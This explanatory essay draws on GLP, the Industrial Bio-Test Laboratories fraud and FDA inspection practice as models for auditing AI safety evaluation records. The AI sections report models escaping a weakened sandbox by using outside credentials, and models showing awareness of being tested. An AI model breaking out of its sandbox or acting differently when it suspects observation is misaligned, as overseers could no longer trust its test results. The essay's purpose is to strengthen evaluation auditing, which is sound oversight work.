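# Good Laboratory Practice and FDA Inspections as Precedents for Auditing AI Evaluation Records

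## Safety tests run by the seller, in medicine, chemicals and AI

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a set of legally binding rules on how laboratories plan, carry out, record, report and archive nonclinical studies. These studies test safety in animals, cells or other laboratory systems rather than in people. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its GLP rules in December 1978, after its inspectors found that laboratories, most notoriously Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, were supplying safety data it could not trust. FDA still inspects laboratories to check that they follow the rules.

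Drug and chemical regulators need rules such as Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) because they rarely test products themselves and instead read studies that the seller ran or paid for. The companies that build the largest AI models also test their own products before release and write up the results, and outsiders rely largely on the company to tell them whether the write-up is complete. GLP has been in use for nearly fifty years, so it is a natural place to look for ways to check what these companies report.

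### Why the seller supplies the evidence

Regulators use the word "sponsor" for the company that wants a product approved and runs or pays for its safety tests. American law requires the sponsor to produce the evidence for food and color additives, animal drugs, human drugs and biological products, medical devices and some electronic products. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025), the agency's instructions to its inspectors, lists what FDA wants to learn from the data: how toxic the substance is, at what dose no harm appears, what risk people would run in a first trial, whether the substance could cause cancer or birth defects, and what level of use the agency can approve. FDA answers these questions from experiments that others run. Its drug center "doesn't actually test drugs itself", apart from some limited research, according to FDA's *Development & Approval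 Process*. The center's physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists review what the sponsor sends.

Chemical regulation works in much the same way. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides and industrial chemicals in the United States. EPA bases its decisions partly on toxicology tests run by or for applicants and manufacturers, according to FDA's instructions for audits that FDA inspectors carry out for EPA.

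Sellers produce the safety evidence for their own products even though they profit from approval. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which deals with risk assessment in the food chain, justifies this on the premise that health is better protected if the applicant has to prove a product safe before selling it than if public authorities have to prove it unsafe before banning it. Under the European and American rule, the seller loses when evidence is missing, because the product stays off the market. If authorities had to prove harm instead, the product would stay on sale until a public laboratory found the harm, and the seller would have an incentive not to help.

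Cost and capacity also limit how much testing and inspection a government can do itself. To run every toxicity study, it would need laboratories on the scale of the industry's own. The same European regulation allows publicly funded studies to verify industry evidence, but only in exceptional cases of high societal importance with serious controversy or conflicting results. Its preamble also calls for authorities to avoid duplicating animal tests where they can, which gives even a rich regulator a reason not to repeat the industry's studies. Inspectors are scarce too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that public agencies with limited capacity tend to inspect in response to complaints or estimated risk, and seldom inspect everyone.

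None of this removes the conflict of interest. Before the 2019 reform, the European Commission recorded complaints from many citizens and organizations that the European Food Safety Authority based its evaluations essentially on studies the applicant had generated and paid for. A citizens' initiative to ban the herbicide glyphosate had raised the same concern. Legislators left the burden of proof on the applicant but added checks. Companies and laboratories must now notify the authority of the studies they start in support of an application, which makes it harder to omit a study with an unfavorable result. The authority also searches the scientific literature and asks third parties whether they know of other data.

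### Sponsor, laboratory and regulator

GLP applies whether a sponsor runs a nonclinical study in its own laboratory or hires a contract laboratory. The American rules, reproduced on the University of Georgia's *Quality Assurance* page, define a "testing facility" as whoever uses the test article (the substance or product under test) in animals or another test system. A facility that both initiates and conducts a study is also its sponsor. A sponsor that contracts out part of the work must tell the contractor that the work belongs to a GLP study.

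One scientist, the study director, is responsible for the conduct and report of the study. A quality assurance unit, whose staff take no part in that study, inspects the work during the study, compares the final report with the data and reports to management. The unit is not independent of the laboratory, however, and a contract laboratory's income comes from sponsors. Raji and colleagues would class the unit's work as a first-party audit, one that an organization conducts on itself. FDA, as a third party, inspects the laboratory, and its reviewers decide what the study means for the product.

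GLP covers only part of the approval process. It excludes studies on human subjects and early exploratory work on whether a substance might be useful. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, laboratory and animal work comes first. The company then asks FDA for permission to test the drug on people, runs trials in three phases with growing numbers of subjects, and applies for approval. FDA then reviews the drug's safety and effectiveness, its labeling and the adequacy of its manufacturing. Human trials are covered by separate rules called good clinical practice, and factories by good manufacturing practice.

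Most AI safety testing resembles the nonclinical stage because it takes place before release and under artificial conditions. Some tests involve people, though. For example, a developer may give teams of biologists a research problem and measure how much the model helps them. The rules for clinical trials may be a better comparison for those tests.

### Four safeguards

Regulators protect seller-made data in four ways, and they combine them because each has a blind spot.

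*Rules on records* come first because the audit of a study and much of an inspection depend on them. FDA inspectors check whether each entry in a study's records is attributable to a named person, legible, made at the time of the observation, original and accurate. Under GLP, raw data means the first recording of an observation. Anyone who corrects it must leave the old entry readable, give a reason, and sign and date the change. Good records let an outsider reconstruct who observed what and when, but they don't prevent someone from deliberately entering a false observation with the correct date and initials.

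In a *study audit*, an auditor compares a finished study's report with its raw data, specimens and protocol, the written plan approved before the study began. The auditor can catch a reported result that isn't in the data, or a departure from the protocol that the report omits, but will miss an error or fabrication that is consistent across the data and the report, or a badly designed study that followed its protocol.

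*An inspection* is a regulator's visit to a laboratory to examine its people, procedures, equipment and records. FDA aims to inspect laboratories about every two years and gives commercial laboratories no notice unless the assigning office decides otherwise. The rules require laboratories to admit inspectors, and if one refuses, FDA will not consider its study in support of an application. Inspectors can judge from the visit whether the laboratory is capable of producing the work it claims, but they directly observe only what happens while they are there and must infer the rest from documents and interviews.

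*A rerun* means doing the test again independently. Unlike the other three, it does not depend on the first laboratory having kept honest records. It cannot fix a badly chosen test, because the second laboratory would repeat the bad choice, and if the two results disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is right. Regulators use reruns sparingly. FDA laboratories can analyze samples of a test article for identity, strength, potency, purity or composition, using the sponsor's or the testing facility's method. This can establish whether the rats received what the report claims, but it does not repeat the study on new animals.

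### Record integrity and validity

Three of these safeguards mainly protect record integrity, which means that the records show completely and truthfully what was done and seen. Integrity is separate from validity, which means that the test measures what people use it to decide.

Suppose a laboratory feeds a new food dye to rats for ninety days and weighs them every week. If a technician skips week nine and makes up the weights, the study has lost record integrity, even if weighing rats is a good way to look for poisoning. An auditor who compared the report with the weighing sheets would find the false weights if the technician had made them up carelessly. Now suppose every weight is genuine, but the regulator wants to know whether the dye causes a cancer that takes eighteen months to appear. A ninety-day study can't answer that question, and the auditor's comparison would not reveal the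 problem because the records are accurate.

The stated purpose of the GLP rules is to assure the quality and integrity of the data, so a certificate of compliance does not show that the product is safe. FDA also wants "scientifically sound protocols", and its reviewers judge whether a study answers the question before them.

### The parts of an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, which people use to judge its risks. In an evaluation from November 2026, the American developer Anthropic tested how readily its model Claude Mythos 5.2 would break out of a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company built a deliberately weakened sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which the model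 could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5.

Behind a figure like 3.1% stand several components, most of which have a rough counterpart in the laboratory.

The *model version* is the test article, and it is harder to identify precisely than a chemical. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable's safeguards block a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older Claude model answers instead, so testing "the model" and testing the product can give different results. Outside testers may also receive a different version from the one released. The AI commentator thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that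 METR, a research organization that measures the abilities of AI models, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

The *task set* is the collection of problems, in this case the 1,800 scenarios. The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and limits and collects its outputs. In this evaluation the harness includes the weakened sandbox, and the same model might well have produced a different percentage in a tighter one. The harness also saves *transcripts*, step-by-step records of what the model received, wrote and did. The transcripts and scoring logs are the raw data. *Scoring* turns each transcript into a mark. A person, a program or another AI model can do the scoring, but somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as using a file from outside the sandbox. The developer then publishes a *system card*, a report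 that accompanies the model and includes a summary of its safety evaluations.

Record integrity does not guarantee validity here either. Suspicion of being tested appeared in the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often than in those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% could be an exact count from complete transcripts and still be a poor guide to what the model does when it sees no sign of a test. OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model before it, according to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

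### Who runs the test and who decides

As is usual, Anthropic ran its own suite of evaluations on Claude Opus 5.5, compared the results with thresholds from its own policy, decided which thresholds the model had crossed and wrote the report, a *System Card* (2026) dated September 22. It concluded, for instance, that Opus 5.5 could help with known types of chemical and biological weapons but had not reached the next level, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic relied on internal measures to judge whether the model could stand in for its researchers, and added that external testing had produced consistent findings.

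System cards can include results unfavorable to the developer. Anthropic discloses that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the released product's extra safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model it compared. In November, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra had met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the first of its released models to do so. Outside groups also run tests, and the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before release. Still, readers can't tell from the published results what a developer left unpublished. FDA inspectors can ask a laboratory for its master schedule, which lists all its studies, but readers of a system card have no such list.

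The larger difference from medicine is that an AI developer typically both supplies the data and draws the conclusion, whereas FDA makes the decision on a drug company's data. Informed people can disagree about the developer's conclusion. When Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, thezvi objected that METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3, in AI research inside the company. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, so it does not prove Anthropic wrong. But there was no reviewer with FDA's standing to settle the disagreement, and the legal powers of European and American authorities over AI developers are still new.

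The other weakness is auditors' access to confidential information. Raji and colleagues found that outside auditors of AI products had struggled to get it, while every audit system they surveyed in other fields had some way to provide it.

Which of the four safeguards carry over to AI evaluation records depends partly on how testing software differs from testing drugs and chemicals. Some differences should help. A harness can save every step of a test without relying on a technician's handwriting, and a rerun needs computing time and access to the right model version instead of two more years and several hundred rats. Other differences make auditing harder. Someone can alter a digital log without leaving the crossed-out entry that a paper notebook would show, unless the system was designed to keep a record of changes. An AI model may also behave better if it suspects it is being tested, which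 is not a concern with rats in a toxicology study.

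## Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories and the record-keeping rules of 1978

Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) was a contract laboratory in Northbrook, Illinois, that tested pesticides, drugs, food additives and soaps on animals for manufacturers and federal agencies. Joseph Calandra founded it in 1953. The journalist Keith Schneider wrote in *Faking It* (1983) that IBT produced 22,000 toxicology studies in about twenty-five years, and he repeated an estimate that it ran 35 to 40 percent of all toxicology tests in the United States. In 1974, FDA itself spent slightly more than $400,000 on four IBT tests.

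Schneider wrote shortly before the trial of IBT's managers and drew heavily on grand jury testimony, so much of what he reports is the prosecution's case. We have better evidence about the study that exposed the laboratory, because the Senate printed FDA's inspection papers in 1977.

### The naproxen study

Naproxen is an anti-inflammatory drug that Syntex sold to arthritis patients as Naprosyn. FDA approved it in March 1976. Patients might take it for years, so FDA wanted a long-term rodent study, and Syntex's only one was a 22-month rat study from IBT.

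Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, picked out the study while spot-checking reports submitted by manufacturers. He later told Schneider that he became suspicious because none of the rats had developed cancer, when old rats normally get some tumors whatever they eat. His recollection may be simplified, because FDA's letter to Syntex at the time complained that IBT had failed to report *all* the tumors, which implies that it reported some. Either way, Gross needed the raw data to demonstrate a problem that he could only suspect from the report.

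In June 1976 Gross went to Northbrook with the FDA pharmacologist Manfred Hein and an investigator from the agency's Chicago office, and they asked for every record of the study. The U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977), the printed record of a hearing, includes their memorandum. The protocol called for weighing the rats every week, about 100 times, and IBT could produce records of 32 weighings. It had no laboratory records of blood tests or eye examinations, and it had post-mortem notes on 30 of the 160 rats. Staff said nobody had made such notes on the 44 rats that survived to the end, and they could not find any for the other 86. Nobody had measured how much naproxen was in the feed, because the contract with Syntex did not specifically ask for it.

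The records that did exist contradicted one another. Technicians recorded control rat 15 as dead on October 26, 1970, then recorded its weight in February 1971 and twelve more times after that. The records listed several rats as dying more than once, usually with different post-mortem findings each time. Rat 27's recorded weight fell from 555 grams to 370 in eleven days, then rose to 590 about two weeks later. In January 1971, the records showed tumors in two females on the high dose. At the next weighing, they showed no tumors in those two but tumors in two other females in the group.

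Gross and Hein thought that nobody had marked the rats clearly, by punching an ear or clipping a toe, and that rats had ended up in the wrong cages. A technician could then have recorded one rat's weight under another rat's number by mistake. This would explain the weights recorded for dead rats without any intent to deceive, but not the averages in the report. IBT gave Syntex an average weight for each of the first thirteen weeks, although the sheets for the first eight were missing. Most of the averages that the inspectors could recalculate did not match the report. For example, the control males weighed an average of 429 grams on January 30, 1970, according to the sheets, but 364 grams according to the report.

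No reviewer at FDA or Syntex could have discovered this from the report, because it gave neither the individual weights nor a measure of how much they varied. FDA told Syntex that FDA scientists had noticed serious deficiencies after half a day at the laboratory, although the full analysis took several weeks. It said Syntex could readily have found the deficiencies too.

Gross also found the abbreviation "TBD/TDA", short for "too badly decomposed/technician destroyed animal", in IBT's records. In a long-term study, a pathologist examines the tissues of dead animals to find out whether the substance harmed them, and decay destroys that evidence. More than half of the dead rats in the naproxen study were badly decayed. Conditions were worst in a room that staff called the Swamp, where a faulty automatic watering system sprayed the cages and flooded the floor. Schneider reports that 80 percent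 of the animals in one two-year study there died.

### From missing data to invented data

Former employees testified about how IBT made complete-looking reports from such records. Philip Smith, a technician in his twenties, had to write the final naproxen report. He and the clinical laboratory manager searched for the last blood and urine results and concluded that nobody had done the tests. Smith left those tables blank and refused to sign. The report came back to him with the tables filled in and his name on the signature page. In the draft he recognized the handwriting of two managers, James Plank and Paul Wright. Plank denied to FDA that he had knowingly entered false information. FDA's inspection partly supports Smith's account, since Gross and Hein also found no laboratory records of blood tests.

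Those tables then misled Donovan Gordon, IBT's pathologist, when he tried to check his own work. He had seen stomach lesions in the naproxen rats, which he attributed to anemia and blamed on the drug. He asked for the raw blood data, and when nobody could find it, he used the table in the report. The values looked normal, so he changed his conclusion and attributed the lesions to causes common in laboratory rats.

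IBT also ran a two-year rat study for the chemical company Monsanto on triclocarban (TCC), the antibacterial ingredient in most deodorant soaps. Gross told the Senate that he could not establish how many animals the study had used. A technician testified that Wright, who had come to IBT from Monsanto, told him to replace dead rats with live ones and not to report the switch. The six-month status report listed no deaths. Gordon found damage to the rats' testicles and attributed it to TCC. He testified that Calandra replaced this finding with a statement that decay had prevented a meaningful examination. Gordon said he signed because he did not want to leave his job. IBT mailed the report in May 1976 but dated it March 1974.

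Asking for raw data is not always enough, as the studies of two pesticides made by Chemagro show. Smith testified that Wright gave him a false table of deaths for the mouse studies. A Canadian regulator grew suspicious and asked for the data on individual mice. Smith then spent more than half his working time for four or five months devising a numbering system that would match the table. Canadian officials and EPA accepted the result, although EPA later ruled the studies invalid.

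### Hearings, shredded files and convictions

On March 10, 1977, FDA's acting commissioner, Sherwin Gardner, told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Edward Kennedy that the naproxen study was unacceptable and that FDA would not have approved the drug had it known this. Naproxen was still on sale, and FDA had to offer Syntex a hearing before withdrawing it. Once FDA approves a drug, the burden of proof shifts to the government. FDA's case rested on untrue statements in the application, not on evidence of harm. Gross testified that he had neither evidence that naproxen caused cancer nor proof that it didn't. Syntex repeated the study and kept selling the drug.

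FDA did not know which other products depended on IBT's work. It had asked the laboratory for a list of all its studies. On its lawyers' advice, IBT said it could name only studies that its clients had already submitted to the government, and it sent these names in batches, client by client. FDA's chief counsel testified that the agency had no legal authority to demand the list.

Kennedy's subcommittee had already examined problems similar to IBT's at G.D. Searle, a large drug manufacturer, and FDA had recommended that a grand jury investigate the company. Prosecutors in Chicago failed to obtain an indictment in 1980. Searle made and sold drugs itself, so FDA could not treat false data as a problem only at contract laboratories.

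In January 1977 Gross warned his superiors that IBT might destroy evidence. In June the laboratory shredded records, which its new president called "entirely inadvertent". Federal investigators told Schneider that IBT had destroyed much of its raw data on the weedkiller 2,4-D, and that data on at least six other pesticides was missing. FDA had no subpoena power and had to turn the case over to the Justice Department, which eventually seized 30,000 documents.

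In 1981 a grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright, Plank and IBT's manager of toxicology, Moreno Keplinger. The indictment in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois) cites the general laws against false statements to the government, mail fraud and wire fraud. No rule on laboratory records had been in force when IBT did the work. Calandra was granted a mistrial in July 1983 because he needed heart surgery. A jury convicted the other three in October, and an appeals court later upheld the verdicts.

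### What the audit counts measure

By early 1983 government auditors had found that more than 10,000 of IBT's studies had helped to register products for the American market, nearly 2,000 of them as primary research. Accounts of the case often give two figures for the share of studies that failed, which count different things.

According to later histories, FDA audited 867 IBT studies and rejected 618 of them, or 71 percent, because of numerous discrepancies between the data and what the laboratory had done. That percentage applies only to the audited studies, not to everything IBT produced, and FDA could reject a study without proof that anyone had lied.

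EPA's review of IBT pesticide studies ended in 1983 with only 16 percent rated valid. According to EPA's account of the program, "validation" meant checking whether the raw data supported the final report. Reviewers separately assessed whether a study met the agency's guidelines, but only if it had passed validation or was at least reliable enough to supplement other data. A study could therefore be rated valid and still be a poor test.

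The remaining 84 percent is not a fraud rate either, because EPA counted some studies as invalid when the manufacturer had chosen not to audit them. EPA also skipped its own review when a manufacturer named a replacement study and agreed to have the IBT study counted as invalid. A company that already had a newer study had little reason to defend the old one. In April 1982 the program also stopped reviewing acute studies, which look at the effects of brief exposure, so the figure is weak evidence about IBT's work of that kind.

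EPA staff disagreed about how bad IBT's work was. Common Dreams' *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), an advocacy article hostile to the agency, quotes a meeting transcript in which one speaker argued that IBT had performed many studies satisfactorily. Elsewhere in the transcript, EPA accepted that more than 80 percent of the results were invalid.

An invalid study does not show whether a chemical is safe. Chemagro's successor company repeated the mouse studies of its two pesticides, and EPA toxicologists found the new studies satisfactory. But IBT had also declared the insecticide toxaphene harmless, and in 1979 the National Cancer Institute finished a two-year study in which toxaphene caused liver cancer in rodents.

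### How FDA's rule answers the failures

FDA proposed its laboratory rule in November 1976, five months after the naproxen inspection. It published the final version, 21 CFR Part 58, in December 1978, and the rule took effect in June 1979. The rule's clauses address nearly every failure at IBT, though FDA did not write every clause with IBT in mind.

The weights recorded for dead rats were probably the result of poor marking. Part 58 requires a laboratory to identify animals that staff take out of their cages and put back, or that they observe over an extended period, and the protocol must state the method of identification.

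IBT never measured the naproxen in the feed, and one technician testified that rats on two-year studies had received the wrong compound more than once. Part 58 requires that the identity, strength, purity and composition of each batch of the test article be determined and documented. A laboratory that mixes the article into feed must check that the mixture is uniform and periodically measure the article's concentration. For any study longer than four weeks, the laboratory must also keep a reserve sample of each batch so that a chemist can later identify the substance. An AI developer could store the exact model version and harness as the equivalent of a reserve sample, since an auditor would need both to rerun an evaluation.

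The *protocol* rules deal with undisclosed changes to a study's plan. IBT killed the naproxen rats after 22 months although the contract specified 24, and Chemagro's mice after 14 months instead of 18. According to Schneider, it told neither client for years. It also took cancer results from another company's study, in which technicians had painted a known carcinogen on the skin of mice, and presented them as results for mice that had eaten it. Part 58 requires a written protocol with the sponsor's approval and the study director's dated signature. The study director must also sign and date every change, give the reason for it, and keep this record with the protocol. A laboratory may still end a study early, but readers of the file can see when and why it decided to do so.

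Responsibility for the naproxen report was divided among several people. Smith drafted it, someone else filled in the tables, and the signature page carried the name of a man who had refused to sign. Part 58 makes the study director the single point of control and requires pathologists and other specialists to write their own signed and dated reports, which go into the final report. Under these rules, Calandra could not simply have deleted Gordon's finding. He would have had to get Gordon to sign a different one, which is close to what he did, according to Gordon's testimony. The signature requirement identifies who is responsible for a finding, but it does not protect that person from pressure by an employer.

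Calandra set up IBT's audit group only after FDA's first visit, and Schneider describes its purpose as limiting the damage. Part 58 requires a *quality assurance unit* that works while each study is running and also compares the final report with the raw data. That comparison would have exposed the false weight averages.

The same unit keeps the *master schedule*, a list of all the laboratory's studies under the rule, indexed by test article. For each study, it gives the animals or other test system, the type of study, the starting date, the current status, the sponsor and the study director. FDA could not get this list from IBT in 1977. The rule still gives the agency no subpoena power, so it can only threaten to reject studies from a laboratory that turns inspectors away.

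Part 58 requires written *standard operating procedures* for routine work, including the care and transfer of animals, the handling of dead or dying ones, post-mortem examination and the storage of data. The study director must authorize any departure, and staff must note it in the raw data. With a procedure for collecting dead animals, each "TBD/TDA" would have been a recorded departure that somebody had to explain, although rats would still have decomposed in the Swamp. Part 58 also requires suitable animal rooms and equipment, and staff must inspect, clean and maintain the equipment.

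IBT staff seldom signed or dated their entries. Part 58 requires laboratory staff to record raw data directly, promptly and legibly in ink, and to sign or initial each entry and date it on the day they make it. They must also sign, date and explain any corrections.

The study director signs and dates the *final report*. Any later change requires a signed amendment that identifies the part changed and gives the reason. IBT's backdated TCC report concealed two years of arguments and revisions, and amendments would have recorded those revisions. The report must also describe any circumstances that may have affected the quality of the data and state where the laboratory keeps the specimens and records.

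Part 58 requires the laboratory to keep those records in an indexed archive with restricted access and a named person in charge. If a study supports an application, the laboratory must keep its records for two years after approval or five years after submission to FDA, whichever is shorter. It must keep the records of a study it never submits for two years after the work ends. These periods are short. Syntex first sent the naproxen study to FDA in March 1972, so on a simple reading the duty to keep the raw data would have lapsed in March 1977, the month of the Senate hearing. The laboratory may discard tissue specimens and reserve samples sooner, once they have deteriorated too far to be worth examining. If a laboratory closes, its records pass to the sponsor's archive.

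### One rat's weight, from the scale to the report

One rat's weight can illustrate FDA's five tests of a record, known by their initials as ALCOA. Suppose a laboratory is running a ninety-day study with ten male rats in each dose group. On day 29 a technician takes rat 14 out of its cage, reads its ear tag and puts it on a scale. She had checked the scale against a standard weight that morning and noted the result in the scale's log. The display reads 312.4 grams. She writes the figure in ink next to the rat's number on that day's sheet and adds her initials, J.K., and the date.

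The entry is *attributable* because the initials connect it to J.K. and the ear tag connects it to rat 14. Many of IBT's entries identified neither the person nor the animal. It is *legible* if an inspector can still read it years later, which is why the rule requires ink. It is *contemporaneous* because J.K. wrote it with the rat in front of her and not from memory at the end of her shift. It is *original* because the sheet is the first place anyone recorded the weight. If she had jotted the figure on a paper towel and copied it afterward, the towel would be the raw data, and the laboratory would have to keep it. The entry is *accurate* if it matches the scale's display and the display was right, and the scale's log is the evidence that the display was right.

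Suppose J.K. writes 321.4 by mistake and notices while the rat is still on the scale. She can lawfully correct the entry by drawing one line through the wrong figure so that it stays readable, writing 312.4 beside it, adding "digits transposed", and initialing and dating the change. If a supervisor decides three weeks later that 321.4 looks too high for this rat, he may not replace it with a more likely number, because nobody can weigh the rat as it was on day 29. He can add a signed and dated note that he doubts the figure, and the study director can explain in the report how the analysis treated it.

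A clerk next copies the group's ten weights into a table, and a program calculates the average. If the clerk copies the crossed-out figure, the average is 0.9 grams too high. The quality assurance unit can find the mistake by tracing the average in the draft report back to the ten weights, and each weight back to its sheet. The final report includes the study director's signature and the unit's statement of when it inspected the study. Years later, an inspector who doubts the average can use the archive's index to find J.K.'s sheet.

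J.K. could still have invented the weight. Gross and Hein caught many of IBT's errors by comparing records that should have agreed, such as the weight sheets and the dates of death. The more records a study produces, and the more people who keep them, the harder it is to invent a set without contradictions. Smith needed months to invent one table of data on dead mice. A computer can produce consistent false entries in moments, so an auditor of digital records needs some assurance that nobody could rewrite them afterward.

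### Electronic records and audit trails

Part 58 has a brief rule for when a scale sends its reading straight to a computer and nobody writes it down in ink. The system must identify the person who enters the data, and any change must preserve the old entry and record the reason, the date and the name of the person who made it.

In 1997 FDA added a general rule on electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR Part 11. Its main safeguard is the *audit trail*, a computer-generated log of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record, with the date and time of each. For rat 14, the trail would show the 321.4 and the time J.K. entered it, then the 312.4 and the time she changed it. The company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record and let FDA examine it. Part 11 also requires companies to verify that their systems work reliably and to restrict access to authorized people.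 An electronic signature must include the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as approval or authorship, and it must be linked to its document so that nobody can transfer it to another. In guidance from 2003 FDA relaxed its enforcement of several of these requirements, including the one on audit trails, but companies still had to follow other rules, such as Part 58's requirements on dates and corrections.

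The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that maintains an international version of GLP, addressed the risk of people turning off the audit trail that monitors them in its Document No. 22 of 2021. Schumacher explains in *GLP*, a summary for the pharmaceutical trade, that users must either be unable to switch the trail off or leave a trace in it when they do. Reviewers need enough expertise and direct access to the system. They may review "by exception", concentrating on unusual events instead of reading every line.

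The OECD document also covers laboratories that still use paper for part of the work. A technician who types handwritten weights into a computer creates what the document calls a hybrid system, and an auditor then has to trace the weights through both the paper and electronic records. Blank forms must be numbered, and quality assurance staff must control how they are issued and check them afterward. Otherwise a technician could throw away a sheet with an awkward result and fill in a new one.

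If an AI evaluation harness saves transcripts as files that the evaluation team can edit or delete, the transcripts would fall short of the standard for J.K.'s scale. An audit trail would fix that, but it would not capture a run that somebody made on another machine and never entered in the system. The numbered forms address the same problem on paper, and an evaluator could likewise number each run before it starts and account for all the numbers at the end.

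### EPA's rules and the 2016 proposal

EPA (1983) announced its own laboratory standards on November 1, days after the IBT verdicts, and described them as consistent with FDA's. One set covers pesticides and the other covers industrial chemicals. The set for industrial chemicals, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires a compliance statement with each study. The submitter must state that the study followed the rules, describe in detail every way it did not, or declare that the submitter neither sponsored nor conducted the study and doesn't know whether it followed the rules. Laboratories must let EPA or FDA staff inspect the facility and copy its records. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes in a review of EPA's program that both agencies run inspections.

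EPA's record retention rules are stricter than FDA's. Records of a study that supports an approved pesticide must be kept for as long as the sponsor holds the registration, which can be decades. EPA may need them if it has to reopen an old decision, as it did with more than two hundred pesticides after IBT.

In August 2016 FDA proposed the largest revision of Part 58 since it wrote the rule. The proposal would require laboratories to adopt a "GLP Quality System", with more duties for management and broader definitions to cover studies that several facilities share. Under the 1978 model one laboratory does nearly everything, while a modern sponsor may send the animals to one contractor, the blood samples to another and the tissue slides to a third. FDA had not finalized the proposal when it issued its 2025 instructions to inspectors, who still enforce the 1978 rule as amended.

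## An FDA inspection and study audit, step by step

FDA enforces the 1978 rule by sending inspectors to see how laboratories work and to compare at least one finished study with its records. Each visit starts with an assignment from one of FDA's product centers, the divisions that review drugs, medical devices, animal drugs and other products. A field inspector leads the team, and a scientist from the center may join as a technical expert.

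### Surveillance and directed inspections

FDA's instructions describe two kinds of visit. In a *surveillance inspection*, inspectors routinely check whether a laboratory follows the rule by looking at the facility and auditing some studies in progress or recently finished. A *directed inspection* has a specific purpose, such as helping a reviewer find out whether an important study in a pending application is reliable, or following up a tip about suspicious data. FDA also sends inspectors back to laboratories that did badly, usually within six months of the laboratory's reply to a warning letter. If a sponsor or an outside auditor has examined a suspect study and sent FDA the results, inspectors can verify that audit.

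Gross already doubted the naproxen report when he visited Northbrook in 1976, so FDA would now call his visit a directed inspection. A surveillance inspection can uncover a problem that nobody suspected, but the inspectors have less information for choosing which studies to examine.

The lack of warning for commercial laboratories is unusual among FDA's research inspections. In December 2025, FDA published *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections*, guidance that Congress had required in a 2022 law. According to the guidance, FDA generally announces inspections so that the right records and people are available, but it can withhold notice if a warning might affect what inspectors find. The guidance leaves the details to the instructions for each type of inspection, so inspections of commercial GLP laboratories are still unannounced by default. Foreign laboratories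 generally get earlier notice than American ones because inspectors need clearance from the host country. On joint inspections in OECD member countries, the national authority that inspects laboratories for GLP compliance usually leads the team.

### Choosing studies from the master schedule

Inspectors ask for a floor plan and a copy of the master schedule entries since the last inspection or for the past two years. On a first inspection, they review the whole schedule. If the laboratory lists studies by code, the inspectors also get the key to the codes.

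The center may have named the studies to audit. If it hasn't, the inspector picks them from the schedule, giving priority to studies intended for FDA. Studies of cancer, reproduction and long-term toxicity are good candidates because they strongly affect safety decisions. The inspector also looks for studies that used several species and involved the full range of the laboratory's work, since auditing one can reveal problems in many departments. The schedule shows how many studies each study director is running, and a director responsible for thirty at once is probably not supervising them all closely.

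Some entries may be marked "non-GLP". A laboratory can legitimately do exploratory work outside the rule, but it could also use the label to keep a badly run safety study away from inspectors. Inspectors select several of these studies and check what kind of work each one was. At a contract laboratory, they also ask who decides whether a study falls under GLP. The laboratory may not know how the sponsor plans to use the results, and FDA's *Guidance for Industry*, an old set of questions and answers on the rule, advises contract laboratories to ask the sponsor.

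If a laboratory leaves a study off the schedule, inspectors can't check the study's label, but the study still uses up animals, cage space and test article. Inspectors compare the laboratory's records of the test article it received and used with the amount in storage, and an unexplained shortage could lead them to the missing study.

An AI developer could misuse labels in much the same way, by calling an evaluation with an embarrassing result a "debugging run" and leaving it out of the system card. To check for this, an auditor would need a list of all runs, including the ones the developer considers unimportant, and would have to inspect the records of some of those. Unlisted runs would still use computing time, so the auditor could compare the list with the usage logs of the company's data centers.

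### Inside the laboratory

If a study is under way, inspectors get its protocol and time their visits to the animal rooms to see the scheduled work. They check that the identification of a sample of animals matches the cage labels and dose groups. They check the daily log against the animals it lists as dead or as having a lump. They also watch whether staff follow the written procedure when mixing the test article into feed. An inspector who had checked the animals at IBT during the naproxen study could have noticed the unmarked rats.

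For computer systems, inspectors ask who designed and tested the software, whether outside contractors run it, and how the laboratory controls changes. They also check that the laboratory has kept earlier versions of its programs. An auditor of AI evaluations would want to check the same things for the harness and the scoring program.

Inspectors confirm that quality assurance staff took no part in the studies they checked and had enough time to check them properly. However, inspectors don't ordinarily get to read what those staff found, because Part 58 exempts the quality assurance unit's records of problems and recommended actions from inspection. FDA gives up this useful evidence so that the staff can be candid with management, in the hope that the laboratory's own checks will work better. Inspectors can still ask management to certify in writing that the unit's inspections took place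 and that somebody followed them up.

### Auditing a finished study

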